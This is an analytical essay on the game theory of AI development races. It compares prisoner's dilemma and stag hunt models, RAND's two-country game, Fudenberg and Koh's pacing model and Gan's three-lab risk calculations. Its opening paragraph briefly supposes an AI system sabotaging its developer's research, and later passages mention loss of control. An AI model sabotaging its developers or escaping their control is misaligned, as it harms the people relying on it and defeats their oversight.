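Some AI failures would hurt mainly the developer. A system might sabotage its developer's research, or fail so badly that customers leave. A rival could even benefit. If the trailing side could learn from the leader's failure and go on to win safely, u_T would equal u_W. With linear utility, and losing safely again valued at one quarter, the gain from leading at a 50 percent risk would be −0.125. A competitor should let its rival go first whenever the risk is above about 43 percent.

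Tan uses the term "sub-existential" for disasters worse than these failures but short of extinction, such as severe economic disruption, the failure of critical infrastructure or the destabilization of democracies. These would probably spread across borders, because rivals use the same networks and trade in the same markets, but they might not harm each rival equally. Tan considers liability most useful for these disasters, since the damage is finite and survivors could claim compensation.

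A physically contained accident can also deprive every developer of the prize. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* gives the example of a disaster that leads to a complete ban on the technology. For companies that care only about profit, such a ban would be a shared loss even if the accident destroyed only one data center.

A developer faces a mixture of these risks, and only the contained part makes following safer than leading. Suppose the total risk is 50 percent, with a 40 percent chance of an accident that ruins only the leader and a 10 percent chance of one that ruins everybody. With linear utility, the gain from leading is 0.375 − 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.275. If the two probabilities are swapped, the gain is 0.375 − 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.35. The developer has a stronger incentive to lead in the second case, even though a catastrophe for everybody is four times as likely.

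### When the loser's AI is dangerous too

The gain formula assumes that only the leader's AI can cause the disaster. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) compares this case with one in which every developer's AI can. If two developers each have an 80 percent chance of avoiding disaster, the overall chance is 80 percent when only the leader's AI can cause one, but 0.8 × 0.8 = 64 percent when either developer's can. Each developer in the paper's model has its own loss from a disaster, which it suffers whichever developer's AI causes it.

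This changes the decision to enter a race. Suppose a rival will build AI regardless, and a competitor that joins in has even odds of winning. If only the winner's AI is dangerous and both sides are equally careful, joining adds no risk, so the competitor should join at any risk short of certain disaster. If the dangers are independent, joining adds a second way for everything to go wrong. With a disaster worth 0 and a win worth 1, the competitor should join only if the risk from its own AI is below

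1 − u_L / (½ + ½ × u_L)

The rival's risk doesn't affect the limit because it reduces the value of joining the race and of staying out by the same proportion. If losing would leave a competitor with a quarter of what a winner has, joining is worthwhile only while the risk added by its own AI is below 60 percent with linear utility, 33 percent with square-root utility and 7 percent when ρ is 0.1. The risk of a shared catastrophe can therefore deter a competitor even when its rival is certain to race, if the competitor's own AI would add to the danger.

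*Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) makes the same comparison with a simple game about starting an AI that repeatedly improves itself. A player who starts one gains 1 but exposes each player to an expected loss. Suppose that loss is 1.5 and the player's rival has already started one. If a second system adds the same expected loss again, the player loses 2 overall by starting and 1.5 by holding back, so it should hold back. If a second system adds no danger, the player loses 0.5 by starting and 1.5 by holding back, so it should start.

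Even when the dangers add up, an expected loss of 0.75 doesn't deter either player. Each does better by starting, whatever the other does, and both end up losing 0.5. The extra danger deters a player only when the player's share of it exceeds the player's gain.

Which assumption is more realistic depends on where the danger comes from. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, disaster strikes when the most advanced technology crosses an unknown threshold. A follower that develops nearly the same technology adds no danger, because the leader has already reached that level. In Gan's model, a catastrophe can begin at any lab. That fits dangers that each developer can suffer separately, such as a failure to contain a system or the theft of a model.

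Many real risks probably lie between the two. Developers that train their systems in similar ways may share a hidden flaw, in which case a second system adds little to the danger from the first. If their methods differ, their failures are more likely to be independent. The total danger is then higher for the same level of risk at each developer, but each developer also has a stronger selfish reason to stay out.

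## When both sides can gain by holding back

A competitor that joins a race already under way may add little to the danger. But if its rival is holding back, the competitor creates all of the danger by racing, and it has to include its own share of the losses from a catastrophe when deciding whether to race. When the risk is large enough, each side does better by holding back as long as the other does.

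### From a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt

The usual argument for racing treats the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever its rival does, although both would prefer that neither raced. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* illustrates this with nuclear weapons. Building them lowers a country's payoff by 1, but if only one country has them, it can take 2 from its rival. So a country gains 1 by building alone. If its rival builds, it loses 1 by building too and 2 by not building. Both countries therefore build and lose 1 each, although they would have lost nothing if neither had built.

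The essay argues that the AI race can instead be a stag hunt, a game in which two hunters can catch a stag only by working together, but each can catch a rabbit alone. Each does best by hunting the stag if the other does too, but a hunter who doubts the other should settle for a rabbit. The game has two Nash equilibria, one in which both cooperate and one in which neither does.

According to the essay, using nuclear weapons is a stag hunt even though building them is a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose peace is worth 0 to each country. A country that strikes first suffers retaliation and gets −2. Each gets −4 if both strike, and a country that holds its fire while its rival strikes gets −5. Each should hold its fire if it expects the other to, but strike if it expects an attack.

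The two games differ in whether racing alone is better than mutual restraint. The risk of a shared catastrophe affects that comparison because a catastrophe can happen if one country races alone, but not if both stop.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt in three steps. They first lower the payoff for racing together from 2 to 1, but the game remains a prisoner's dilemma because the payoff is still 4 for racing alone and 3 for mutual restraint. They then lower the payoff for racing alone to 3, mainly because a lead may not bring dominance. Finally, they raise the payoff for mutual restraint to 5, because cooperation could make AI safer and war less likely. The numbers only rank the outcomes, and the last two steps depend on judgments about politics as well as on the shared risk. But a country that races alone can also lose control of its AI, and a large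 enough risk of this would by itself end the prisoner's dilemma.

### RAND's two-country game

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) calculates how large the risk must be for both sides to gain by holding back, using a game between two identical countries. Each country chooses either a baseline pace or an accelerated pace that gives less priority to limiting risks. Exactly one country will develop AGI. That country gets A, and the other gets a smaller amount, B.

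If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the other's chance falls to x, which is less than one half. Acceleration by either country costs both of them c, which stands for dangers such as loss of control, new weapons of mass destruction and conflict between great powers. Each country's expected payoff is then as follows:

| | Rival keeps to baseline | Rival accelerates |
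|---|---|---|
| Country keeps to baseline | (A + B) / 2 | x × A + (1 − x) × B − c |
| Country accelerates | (1 − x) × A + x × B − c | (A + B) / 2 − c |

If the rival accelerates, the country pays c whatever it does, so it should accelerate too. The shared cost cancels out, just as it does in Tan's model. If the rival keeps to baseline, accelerating raises the country's chance of being first by 0.5 − x, but it also brings on the cost. The game is therefore a prisoner's dilemma if

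(0.5 − x) × (A − B) > c

and a stag hunt if c is larger than the left-hand side. Abraham and colleagues call the second case a coordination game.

For example, let A be 10, B be 4 and x be 0.2. Mutual restraint then gives each country 7, and accelerating alone adds 0.3 × 6 = 1.8 before the cost c. If c is 1, a country that accelerates alone gets 7.8, so neither can rely on the other's restraint. If c is 3, it gets only 5.8, so each country should keep to baseline if it expects the other to.

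We can see the effect of concave utility by replacing the fixed cost with a probability of catastrophe. Suppose that if either country accelerates, a disaster worth 0 happens with probability q, while a safe win is worth 1. As in earlier examples, the loser keeps a quarter of what a winner would have, and utility is x^ρ, where x is now the amount of resources. If a country that doesn't accelerate has a 20 percent chance of beating one that does, the game becomes a stag hunt when q is above 26 percent with linear utility, 17 percent with square-root utility and 4 percent when ρ is 0.1. If the loser gets nothing, the threshold is 37.5 percent for all three utility functions.

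### When countries can choose again

Abraham and colleagues also let the game run over many rounds, because AGI won't arrive immediately after countries choose a pace. In each round, AGI fails to arrive with probability p, and the countries earn returns from less advanced AI while they wait. If p is 0.9, AGI takes ten rounds on average, nine of which bring only these interim returns.

Suppose first that each country sticks to one pace until AGI arrives. If a country that accelerates alone earns 0.2 more per round than it would under mutual restraint, it earns an extra 1.8 over nine rounds. In the example above, restraint is then stable only if the shared cost exceeds 3.6, instead of 1.8. Profits earned before AGI arrives can therefore be as strong a reason to accelerate as the hope of building it first.

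Restraint is much easier to sustain if countries can respond to each other. Under a "grim trigger" strategy, both keep to baseline until one accelerates, and then both accelerate forever. A country that cheats accelerates alone for only one round, but it still faces the full loss when AGI arrives. If mutual acceleration brings the same interim returns as mutual restraint, the loss needed to deter cheating falls from 3.6 to 0.36.

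That tenfold reduction depends on quick detection. By the same calculation, the shared cost would have to exceed about 1.5 if the rival took five rounds to notice, and about 2.3 if it took ten. Abraham and colleagues therefore stress the need for ways to verify what a rival is doing.

They also assume that both countries agree about the costs and benefits. If one country in the one-round example believes that c is 1 and the other believes that c is 3, the first accelerates whatever the other does. The second should expect this and accelerate too, although it would have preferred mutual restraint.

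Roussel and colleagues make a similar distinction in their model of racing and pausing. They call a case "Trust" when both states would keep a mutual pause but each fears the other won't, and "Preemption" when a race is the only stable outcome. Preemption is most common when the states are nearly equal.

### Why fear of losing doesn't move the switch point

RAND's countries can slow the race down, but one of them still wins it. In the LessWrong essay, if both sides hold back, nobody builds superintelligence, and each side gets 0. Let winning be worth 1, losing −1 and doom −9. If both sides race, each has an even chance of winning. The payoffs then depend on the risk of doom:

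| Risk of doom | Both hold back | Race alone | Both race | Hold back alone | Type of game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 | 0.5 | −0.45 | −1.4 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 20% | 0 | −1 | −1.8 | −2.6 | Stag hunt |

The game changes when the risk of catastrophe reaches the break-even risk against a deal, which is 10 percent here. Making defeat worse doesn't change this figure, because a side that breaks a pause is racing alone and can't be defeated.

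In RAND's game, by contrast, making defeat worse lowers B, because mutual restraint still leaves each country with an even chance of losing. This raises the cost needed to make restraint stable. Fear of losing can therefore undermine an agreement to develop AI more carefully, even when both sides would keep to it, but not a trusted agreement to stop.

According to the essay's notes, if winning would help a side more than losing would hurt it, both sides may prefer a race to a mutual pause when the risk of catastrophe is very low. If losing is valued at −0.5 instead of −1, both prefer the race when the risk is below about 2.7 percent.

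### How much trust restraint requires

Fear of losing matters a great deal once a side begins to doubt its rival. In a stag hunt, a side should hold back only if it thinks its rival is likely enough to do the same. We can find the minimum probability by comparing what the side gives up in each case. Let G be how much better mutual restraint is than racing alone, and let H be how much better racing together is than holding back alone. Holding back is worthwhile if the probability that the rival holds back is above

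H / (G + H)

With the essay's payoffs and a 20 percent risk, G is 1 and H is 0.8, so a side needs to be at least 44 percent confident that its rival will hold back. The next table gives the required confidence at other levels of risk and for a side that thinks losing is as bad as doom.

| Risk of doom | Confidence needed if losing is worth −1 | Confidence needed if losing is worth −9 |
|---|---|---|
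| 11% | 90% | 98% |
| 20% | 44% | 80% |
| 50% | 11% | 38% |

When the risk of catastrophe is just above the switch point, restraint is an equilibrium in theory, but the slightest suspicion that the other side will race would end it. At higher risks, restraint can hold despite a lot of doubt, even between sides that dread losing.

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that a race to superintelligence is one of these high-risk cases. They call it a "trust dilemma," another name for a stag hunt. They start from the belief among supporters of racing that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage. An AI able to overpower every army could also overpower the state that built it. And to gain such an advantage before rivals could react, the leader would need extremely rapid progress, leaving little time to develop ways to control the AI.

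Katzke and Futerman add two more dangers for the leader. Nuclear-armed rivals might attack the project to stop it, and the few people in charge of a superintelligence could use it to end democracy at home. If they are right, the race could be a disaster for the winner even if it keeps control of its AI.

In their illustration, each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. The other two payoffs are reversed in the printed table, given the game they describe. With those corrected, a side that races alone gets 2 and a side that holds back alone gets 0. Holding back is then the better choice even for a side that is only about 11 percent confident the other will do the same, which fits their conclusion that verification could be "far from perfect and still enable cooperation."

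Another example in the same paper requires far more trust. The United States believes that building superintelligence carries a 10 percent risk of losing control, and that if it holds back, there is a 20 percent chance that China will build it instead. It considers a loss of control and Chinese dominance equally bad, so it builds. It would hold back only if it were more than 90 percent confident that China would too. So even if a race is a stag hunt, weak verification may not be enough.

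Concave utility can reduce the trust each side needs to hold back. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 20 percent whoever wins, the loser keeps a quarter of what a winner would have, and mutual restraint guarantees each side a half share. Racing alone is worth 0.8. The half share is worth 0.5 with linear utility and 0.71 with square-root utility, so in both cases a side does better to race even if it is sure its rival will hold back. When the utility exponent ρ is 0.1, the half share is worth 0.93. The game is then a stag hunt, and a side should hold back if it is at least 28 percent confident that its rival will.

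What each side expects may also depend on whether others are already racing. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* suggests that not starting is the natural default in a stag hunt over self-improving AI. That is plausible if nobody has started, but competitors that see each other racing have less reason to expect restraint. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argued in 2025 that a true race to AGI hadn't begun, since governments were investing little in frontier AI and researchers still moved freely between leading labs and countries. They take no position on whether to race against a rival that is certain to race, because they think no such rival exists. A country that races could even convince others that they must race too, and so create the rival it fears.

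### The case that cheating would be decisive

Many supporters of racing doubt that any agreement could last. The LessWrong essay quotes two of them. Aschenbrenner argues that governments that take AGI seriously enough to fear it will also see that economic and military predominance is at stake. A government that fell months behind could stay behind forever, so each would be tempted to break out of a treaty and would fear that others were about to. He expects any treaty to be extremely unstable, and points out that countries have struggled even with climate treaties, which he considers much easier.

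Hunter Ash argues that nuclear deterrence works because a country can build weapons without firing them. If AGI is as dangerous as safety advocates believe, building it and firing it "are the same action." A country that kept to a treaty would have nothing to retaliate with when it discovered that another country had cheated. Ash also thinks compliance would be nearly impossible to enforce.

In the models, a state above the switch point has no incentive to cheat, even if it is sure that nobody will notice, which partly answers the objection. Hiding the work from rivals would not protect the state from its own AI. The essay concludes that a treaty in this situation wouldn't strictly need enforcement, only a way for each side to be sure of the other. The comparison with climate treaties is weak for the same reason. A country that pollutes while others cut their emissions usually gains by it,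 whereas a country that builds a very dangerous AI while others hold back may not.

But the models don't measure what governments believe about the risk. With the essay's payoffs, a government that puts the risk at 5 percent gains by cheating, and its rivals may not know its estimate. A government that puts the risk at 20 percent may then race because it fears that a rival's estimate is lower.

A pause could also become less stable as it reduced the risk. If researchers used the time to cut the risk from 20 to 5 percent, the stag hunt in the example would become a prisoner's dilemma, and each side would be tempted to build first. Guaranteeing each side a share of the benefits would help, because both would then gain by holding back even at a lower risk.

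Katzke and Futerman think a state would find it very hard to cheat by building superintelligence in secret, because the project would need huge data centers that other countries could see. Whistleblowers, outside auditors and monitoring devices on chips could provide further checks. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that inspections have often been an obstacle to arms control, because an inspection thorough enough to prove compliance may also expose military secrets. They expect this problem to be smaller for superintelligence than for AI in general, since a superintelligence project would be easy to distinguish from civilian AI. But an easy distinction is doubtful as long as companies sell their most advanced models to the public and use the income to build the next ones.

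Detection may also become harder over time. Katzke and Futerman warn, as do Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, that better algorithms, or methods for training a model across many small sites, could make large data centers unnecessary. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that penalties would have to be very strong and might have to apply to quite small violations, and that few concrete proposals for such penalties exist.

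### Two firms that choose their speed

Most of these games offer only two choices and ignore progress in safety research. *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, which Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh released in September 2026, includes both speed and safety progress. They wrote it after Amodei called for companies to pace the frontier and the heads of several other American AI companies voiced support. Pacing the frontier means slowing AI development so that safety research can keep up. Fudenberg and Koh ask whether two firms that care only about profit would do this voluntarily.

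Each firm chooses a speed between 0 (a complete pause) and 1 (the fastest possible development), and can change it at any time. A firm's capability is the total progress it has made. Safety research advances at a fixed rate g, which is between 0 and 1. There is no danger as long as safety research keeps up with the more capable firm. Once that firm moves ahead, disaster strikes at a certain hazard rate and permanently ends both firms' profits. The danger continues even during a pause, until safety research catches up.

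A firm's profit rises at rate α with its own capability and falls at rate β with its rival's. If A₁ is the firm's own capability and A₂ its rival's, its profit at each moment is

exp(α × A₁ − β × A₂)

where α is larger than β, so progress by both firms raises both their profits.

Consider two firms that start level with each other and with safety research. If both race, their profits grow at α − β. If both keep pace with safety research, profits grow at only g × (α − β), but there is no danger. With a discount rate of r and a constant hazard λ, the value of each path, as a multiple of current annual profit, is

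joint pacing: 1 / (r − g × (α − β))

joint racing: 1 / (r + λ − (α − β))

The hazard lowers the value of future profits in the same way as a higher discount rate, because a firm earns those profits only if disaster hasn't struck. Joint pacing is worth more when

λ > (1 − g) × (α − β)

The right-hand side is the extra profit growth that firms get by racing together. If g is 0.5 and α − β is 0.10, racing raises growth from 5 to 10 percent a year, so pacing is better for the firms once the hazard exceeds 5 percent a year. With a 15 percent discount rate and a 7 percent hazard, pacing is worth 10 years of current profit and racing about 8.3.

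A single firm faces a different calculation if its rival will race regardless. A leader can still remove the danger for a while by slowing to the pace of safety research. This costs it (1 − g) × α of profit growth. The rival's progress hurts its profits either way, so β drops out of the comparison. If α is 0.20 and β is 0.10, the leader gains by slowing down only when the hazard is above 10 percent a year. These two cutoffs divide the model into three regions:

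| Hazard in the example | Is always racing an equilibrium? | Is pacing an equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|
| Below 5% a year | Yes | No |
| 5% to 10% a year | Yes | Yes |
| Above 10% a year | No | Yes |

In the middle region, the race is much like a stag hunt. Both firms prefer joint pacing, but neither can bring it about alone.

In the pacing equilibrium, a leader that is level with safety research and ahead of its rival advances only as fast as safety allows. The rival races until it catches up, and then both keep the slower pace. The leader doesn't worry about being overtaken, because the rival doesn't want to enter the dangerous zone alone.

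If both firms are already ahead of safety research, they pause only if it can catch up soon enough. With a hazard of 7 percent and the other numbers above, the formulas imply that two evenly matched firms will wait up to about 20 months. If the wait would be longer, they never pause. An agreement that would have worked early in a race can therefore fail later, even though the danger per year is the same.

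When safety research is faster, firms give up less growth by waiting. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.9 in the example, the hazard needed for pacing falls from 5 to 1 percent a year. In more general versions of the model where the hazard rises as AI moves further ahead of safety, patience also favors pacing, because patient firms care more about the greater dangers to come.

Fudenberg and Koh consider agreements in which both firms pace until one of them races, after which both race forever. When the hazard is never high enough for a leader to slow down alone, permanent pacing is possible only if both firms prefer it to permanent racing, because the threat of a race wouldn't deter a firm that preferred racing.

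Even the 5 percent cutoff leaves the public exposed to a lot of danger. A hazard of 5 percent a year amounts to a 39 percent chance of disaster within ten years, and the firms in the example would race at any lower hazard because they count only their own lost profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms would be more willing to slow down if they also cared about the harm to society.

### What happens when capabilities are hidden

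Fudenberg and Koh also address the fear of secret breakouts. AI companies use new models internally before releasing them, so they assume a lag of L years before a new model affects profits and danger and becomes visible to the rival. A firm that cheats on joint pacing can then race for L years before its rival notices, which gives it a lead of (1 − g) × L. The rival can never close that lead if both race from then on.

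If the hazard is below the lower cutoff, joint pacing fails however short the lag is. If it is above the upper cutoff, joint pacing can survive any lag. Between the cutoffs, there is a longest lag that restraint can survive. With α = 0.20, β = 0.10, g = 0.5 and a 15 percent discount rate, their formula gives these limits:

| Hazard | Longest lag at which pacing survives |
|---|---|
| 5.1% a year | About 2.4 months |
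| 5.5% a year | About 1 year |
| 7% a year | About 4.7 years |
| 10% a year or more | No limit |

Secrecy doesn't always ruin an agreement. When the hazard is barely high enough to justify holding back, a few months of hidden progress make cheating worthwhile. At higher hazards, what a cheater gains from its lead doesn't make up for the danger it creates.

In the model, though, a cheater gains higher profits, not the permanent dominance that Aschenbrenner and Ash fear. Raising α to 0.50 and β to 0.40 makes a lead more valuable. Since α − β is still 0.10, joint pacing still becomes better than joint racing at a hazard of 5 percent. But at a hazard of 7 percent, the longest tolerable lag falls from 4.7 years to just under one. Similarly, in the LessWrong game, a greater fear of losing does not change the switch point, but it means restraint requires much more trust.

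When capabilities are hidden, both firms racing also remains an equilibrium, however high the hazard. If the two firms are level and only one slows down, the other advances the frontier just as fast, so the danger doesn't fall. A high hazard makes an agreement possible, but the firms still have to reach it.

Firms could shorten the lag by revealing their internal progress. Fudenberg and Koh suggest letting an outside evaluator, such as the research group METR, work inside each company and track what it is developing. In *Racing to Ruin*, however, quicker detection can sometimes backfire. They also find that when trust is high, two firms that are both willing to stop are very unlikely to race forever.

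### How square-root utility halves the cutoff

The firms in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* have linear utility, so a doubling of profit is twice as good. The effect of concave utility is easy to calculate because profit is an exponential function. If a competitor's utility is the square root of its profit, then its utility at each moment is

exp((α / 2) × A₁ − (β / 2) × A₂)

This has the same form as before, with α and β both cut in half. Disaster is still worth 0, since the square root of 0 is 0. The rest of the analysis carries over, and joint pacing becomes better than joint racing when

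λ > (1 − g) × (α − β) / 2

In the example, the cutoff for joint pacing falls from 5 to 2.5 percent a year. Racing still doubles the growth rate of profit, but it raises the growth rate of utility only from 2.5 to 5 percent, so a smaller hazard cancels the gain. The hazard at which a leader should slow down alone also halves, from 10 to 5 percent. Because a hazard of 7 percent is above that level, joint pacing between these competitors could survive any lag, compared with a lag of up to 4.7 years under linear utility. With utility x^ρ, both linear-utility cutoffs are multiplied by ρ, so if ρ is 0.1, joint pacing is better at any hazard above 0.5 percent a year.

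Real competitors may not have such preferences. An investor who owns shares in many companies has little reason to be risk-averse about any one company's profits, so a firm run for such investors would behave more like a competitor with linear utility. Square-root utility is more plausible for a founder whose wealth is mostly in one company, or for a government that cares more about its people's prosperity than about outdoing its rivals.

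## How much risk competition adds in calibrated models

Fudenberg and Koh's cutoffs show when firms would agree to slow down, but not how much danger a race adds. Gan calculates the added danger for three AI labs in an illustrative scenario. Gan assumes the inputs rather than measuring them from real labs, so the comparisons between cases are more useful than any single percentage.

### How speed creates danger and time removes it

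The model covers the period from when AI can automate the engineering work of machine learning to when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. This takes 18 months at full speed, which means that each lab uses 50 percent of its computing power for research that makes AI more capable, 5 percent for safety research and 45 percent for serving customers. A lab chooses only the share for capability research. Safety research stays at 5 percent, and customers get the rest.

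Halving a lab's research share of compute to 25 percent delays its progress by only about four months, from 18 months to 22.1. Research speed depends on the square root of research compute, so halving that compute cuts speed by less than half. Each lab's total compute also doubles every six months, so a slower lab has more compute by the time it reaches the later stages.

Using a powerful AI is dangerous for as long as it continues, and training a stronger one adds danger with each step up in capability. Safety knowledge reduces both dangers, and a year of safety research cuts the hazard at every later level of capability by about 64%. A lab that goes slower therefore knows more about safety when it reaches each level, but spends longer exposed to the danger at that level.

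The cumulative hazard, H, is the sum of the hazard over the whole period, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − exp(−H). Gan sets this probability at 75 percent for a full-speed race, a figure from a scenario by the AI Futures Project. That makes H about 1.39. Three quarters of H comes from the second half of the capability range, which a full-speed race crosses in its last three months.

The value of a month, V, is how much H falls when development takes one month longer. At full speed, the safety knowledge gained in an extra month lowers H by 0.108, and the extra exposure raises it by 0.026. V is therefore 0.083 (calculated from unrounded figures), which Gan writes as 8.3 percent a month. If all three labs took one more month, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75 to about 73 percent. V is smaller when labs are going slowly, because their safety knowledge has already removed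 most of the danger.

### When a lab stops speeding up

If there is no catastrophe, each lab has a business worth B, and one lab also wins a prize, Π, for commercial leadership. In the main example, Π is three times B, so the winner ends up with 4B and each of the others with B. A catastrophe that starts at any lab leaves them all with nothing.

Finishing early helps a lab win but doesn't guarantee it. Each month of lead multiplies its odds against a given rival by exp(κ), where κ measures how decisive a lead is. Gan sets κ at 0.075, so a one-year lead multiplies the odds by about 2.5. A lab that finishes a year before two evenly matched rivals has a 55 percent chance of winning, compared with one third if all three finish together.

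If a lab finishes at time T and wins with probability p, its expected payoff is

exp(−H − r × T) × (p × Π + B)

where r is the monthly discount rate and H is now the average of the labs' cumulative hazards. To find the speed at which the labs settle, suppose that N labs are going equally fast and one considers finishing a month sooner. We can express each effect of this change as a fraction of the lab's expected payoff.

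A lab that speeds up loses V/N from the extra danger, because each lab is the source of only one Nth of the industry's hazard. The same danger threatens the other labs' businesses, but the lab ignores their losses. These ignored losses are the hazard externality. With three labs, each counts only a third of the damage that its speed does to the industry.

Finishing a month sooner also brings the payoff forward, which is worth r. And it raises the lab's chance of winning by κ × p × (1 − p), or κ × (N − 1)/N² when every lab starts with a chance of 1/N. We multiply this by Π and divide by the lab's expected holdings, Π/N + B. The result is κ × (N − 1) × π/N, where

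π = Π / (Π + N × B)

is the prize's share of everything the labs could earn between them. A lab stops speeding up when the cost equals the two gains:

V/N = r + κ × (N − 1) × π/N

Multiplying by N gives the condition for a race in equilibrium:

V = Nr + κ(N − 1)π

Gan calls the right-hand side a hurdle because a lab will take another month only if that reduces the hazard by at least this much. With three labs, a discount rate of 0.25 percent a month and π at 0.50, the hurdle is 8.25 percent a month. Of this, 0.25 comes from impatience, 0.50 from the hazard externality and 7.5 from the contest.

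The hurdle is 33 times as high when labs race as when a common rule sets the same research share for every lab. Under the common rule, the labs finish together, so none gains a lead by going faster, and the rule accounts for the danger to all of them. The only remaining reason to hurry is to receive the payoff sooner, so the labs should slow down until V equals r, which is 0.25 percent a month.

The danger from rivals doesn't affect a lab's hurdle. It multiplies the lab's payoff by a factor that the lab can't change, so it drops out of the decision, as the disaster term does in Tan's model. But it greatly reduces the value of racing. If a catastrophe destroyed only the lab where it started, without changing the contest for the prize, each lab in the 18-month race would survive with a probability of 63 percent instead of 25 percent. Sharing the loss therefore lowers the value of racing by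 about 60 percent without changing how fast the labs race.

### The race and the common rule

The next table compares the race to a common rule and to two partial remedies. Under the first remedy, labs still compete for the prize but count all the damage their own research does. Under the second, they ignore the damage they do to rivals, but speed no longer helps them win the prize.

| | Hurdle, % a month | Research share | Time taken | Probability of catastrophe |
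|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 8.25 | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Race without the hazard externality | 2.75 | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Race without the contest | 0.75 | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.25 | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Research continues even at a share of 0.06 percent. Compute grows nearly 3,000-fold in 69 months, so by the end that share is more than all the compute a lab had at the start. But the low risk depends on a delay of years. If the common rule can delay the finish by at most 12 months, the best research share is 7.7 percent and the probability of catastrophe is still 47 percent.

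After allowing for risk and delay, the common rule is worth about 3.3 times as much to each lab as the race. A voluntary promise to follow it would still fail, because at the slow pace another month of delay reduces the hazard by only 0.25 percent, and a competing lab would delay only for a reduction of at least 8.25 percent.

Gan's common rule maximizes the labs' combined payoff. It leaves out harm to everyone else, and also what customers gain or lose when better AI arrives later.

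### Why the contest explains 91 percent of the gap, or 39 percent

Coordination reduces the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 6 percent. Removing the contest first lowers it to 12 percent, and removing the hazard externality accounts for the rest. In this order, the contest accounts for 63 of the 69 percentage points, or 91 percent of the reduction.

If we remove the hazard externality first, the probability falls from 75 to 33 percent. Removing the contest then lowers it by only another 27 points, which is 39 percent of the gap.

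The share of the gap we attribute to each force depends on which we remove first, because the two multiply each other. The racing hurdle is 3 × (0.25 + 2.5). The 3 comes from the hazard externality, since a lab that counts only a third of the damage gives three times as much weight to any private gain from speed. The contest adds 2.5 to the 0.25 from impatience, which makes that private gain 11 times as large. Together, the externality and the contest raise the hurdle 33-fold. We attribute much of their joint effect to whichever we remove first, and neither order is more correct. Averaging the two orders attributes 65 percent of the gap to the contest.

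Gan's way of setting κ can also overstate the effect of the contest. Labs in the scenario put half their compute into research, a pace at which V is 8.3 percent a month. Impatience and the hazard externality can explain a hurdle of only 0.75 percent, so Gan sets κ to account for the rest. If real labs hurry for another reason, such as fear of a foreign rival, κ would include the effect of that too.

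### How the results change with the assumptions

The starting level of danger matters most. Gan repeats the analysis with a 25 percent probability of catastrophe at full speed, again choosing κ so that labs put half their compute into research.

| | 75% at full speed | 25% at full speed |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of catastrophe under a common rule | 5.8% | 3.8% |
| Racing hurdle | 8.3% a month | 1.7% a month |
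| Contest's share of the gap, if removed first | 91% | 69% |
| Contest's share of the gap, if removed second | 39% | 20% |
| Average of the two orders | 65% | 44% |

Competition now adds 21 percentage points of risk instead of 69. A safer race gives labs less reason to slow down, so a weaker contest is enough to explain their speed. The contest now raises the private gain from speed only 2.3-fold, while the hazard externality still triples the hurdle, so the contest is also less important than the externality on average.

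If the probability of catastrophe at full speed is below about 11.8 percent, impatience and the hazard externality are enough to push labs beyond a 50 percent research share, so the contest isn't needed to explain it.

A longer race changes the results little. When the full-speed period lasts 36 months instead of 18, a common rule reduces the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 4 percent, and removing the contest alone achieves 65 points of that 71-point reduction. Short races are harder to model. The same danger falls within fewer months, so each extra month of exposure adds more risk and slowing down is less valuable. If the period is shorter than about 13 months, no value of κ makes a 50 percent research share an equilibrium. With κ kept at 0.075, labs in a nine-month period put 95 percent of their compute into research, the model's maximum, and the probability of catastrophe is 77 percent.

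The assumed racing speed moderately affects the risk. The probability of catastrophe is 66 percent if Gan sets κ so that labs choose a research share of 25 percent, and 79 percent if κ is set for a share of 75 percent.

Fixing safety research at 5 percent of compute is a bigger simplification. Labs gain nothing from serving customers in this model, so a lab free to choose would move the compute used for customers into safety. When Gan instead requires every lab to use 25 percent of its compute for safety, the labs raise their research share to 75 percent, leaving nothing for customers. The probability of catastrophe falls to 54 percent, compared with 4 percent if a common rule also controls research. Labs also speed up when safety methods improve. Making safety research 25 percent more productive would cut the probability from 75 to 63 percent if the labs kept the same pace, but because they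 speed up, it falls only to 66 percent.

Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, considers a regulator that can move compute between uses. Shifting some of it from customers to safety, especially early on, lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent, or from 25 to 14 percent in the less dangerous case. This calculation doesn't include competing labs that might respond by speeding up.

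### Restraint by one lab, and open research

If one lab alone adopts the 0.06 percent research share, its two rivals reduce theirs from 50 to 35 percent. The probability of catastrophe falls to 57 percent, a drop 27 percent as large as the one a common rule would achieve. The fraction is similar for a milder cut. If one lab alone goes down to 10 percent, the risk falls by 30 percent as much as it would if all three labs had the same limit.

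Gan applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed in September 2026. The companies promised safety controls and outside audits but accepted no limit on speed. The audits could improve safety work, but they don't change the hurdle, so each lab still gains as much by hurrying as before.

Sharing every research finding immediately would, in theory, slow the labs to the pace set by the common rule. No lab could get ahead of the others, so there would be no contest. Each lab's research would also move the whole industry forward, so the benefits of its speed would be shared as widely as the danger. A lab would then give the two the same relative weight as they have under the common rule. In practice, labs would keep some findings private or publish them late, which would bring back part of the contest. Foreign rivals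 could also use whatever the labs published.

### What happens if the labs are risk-averse

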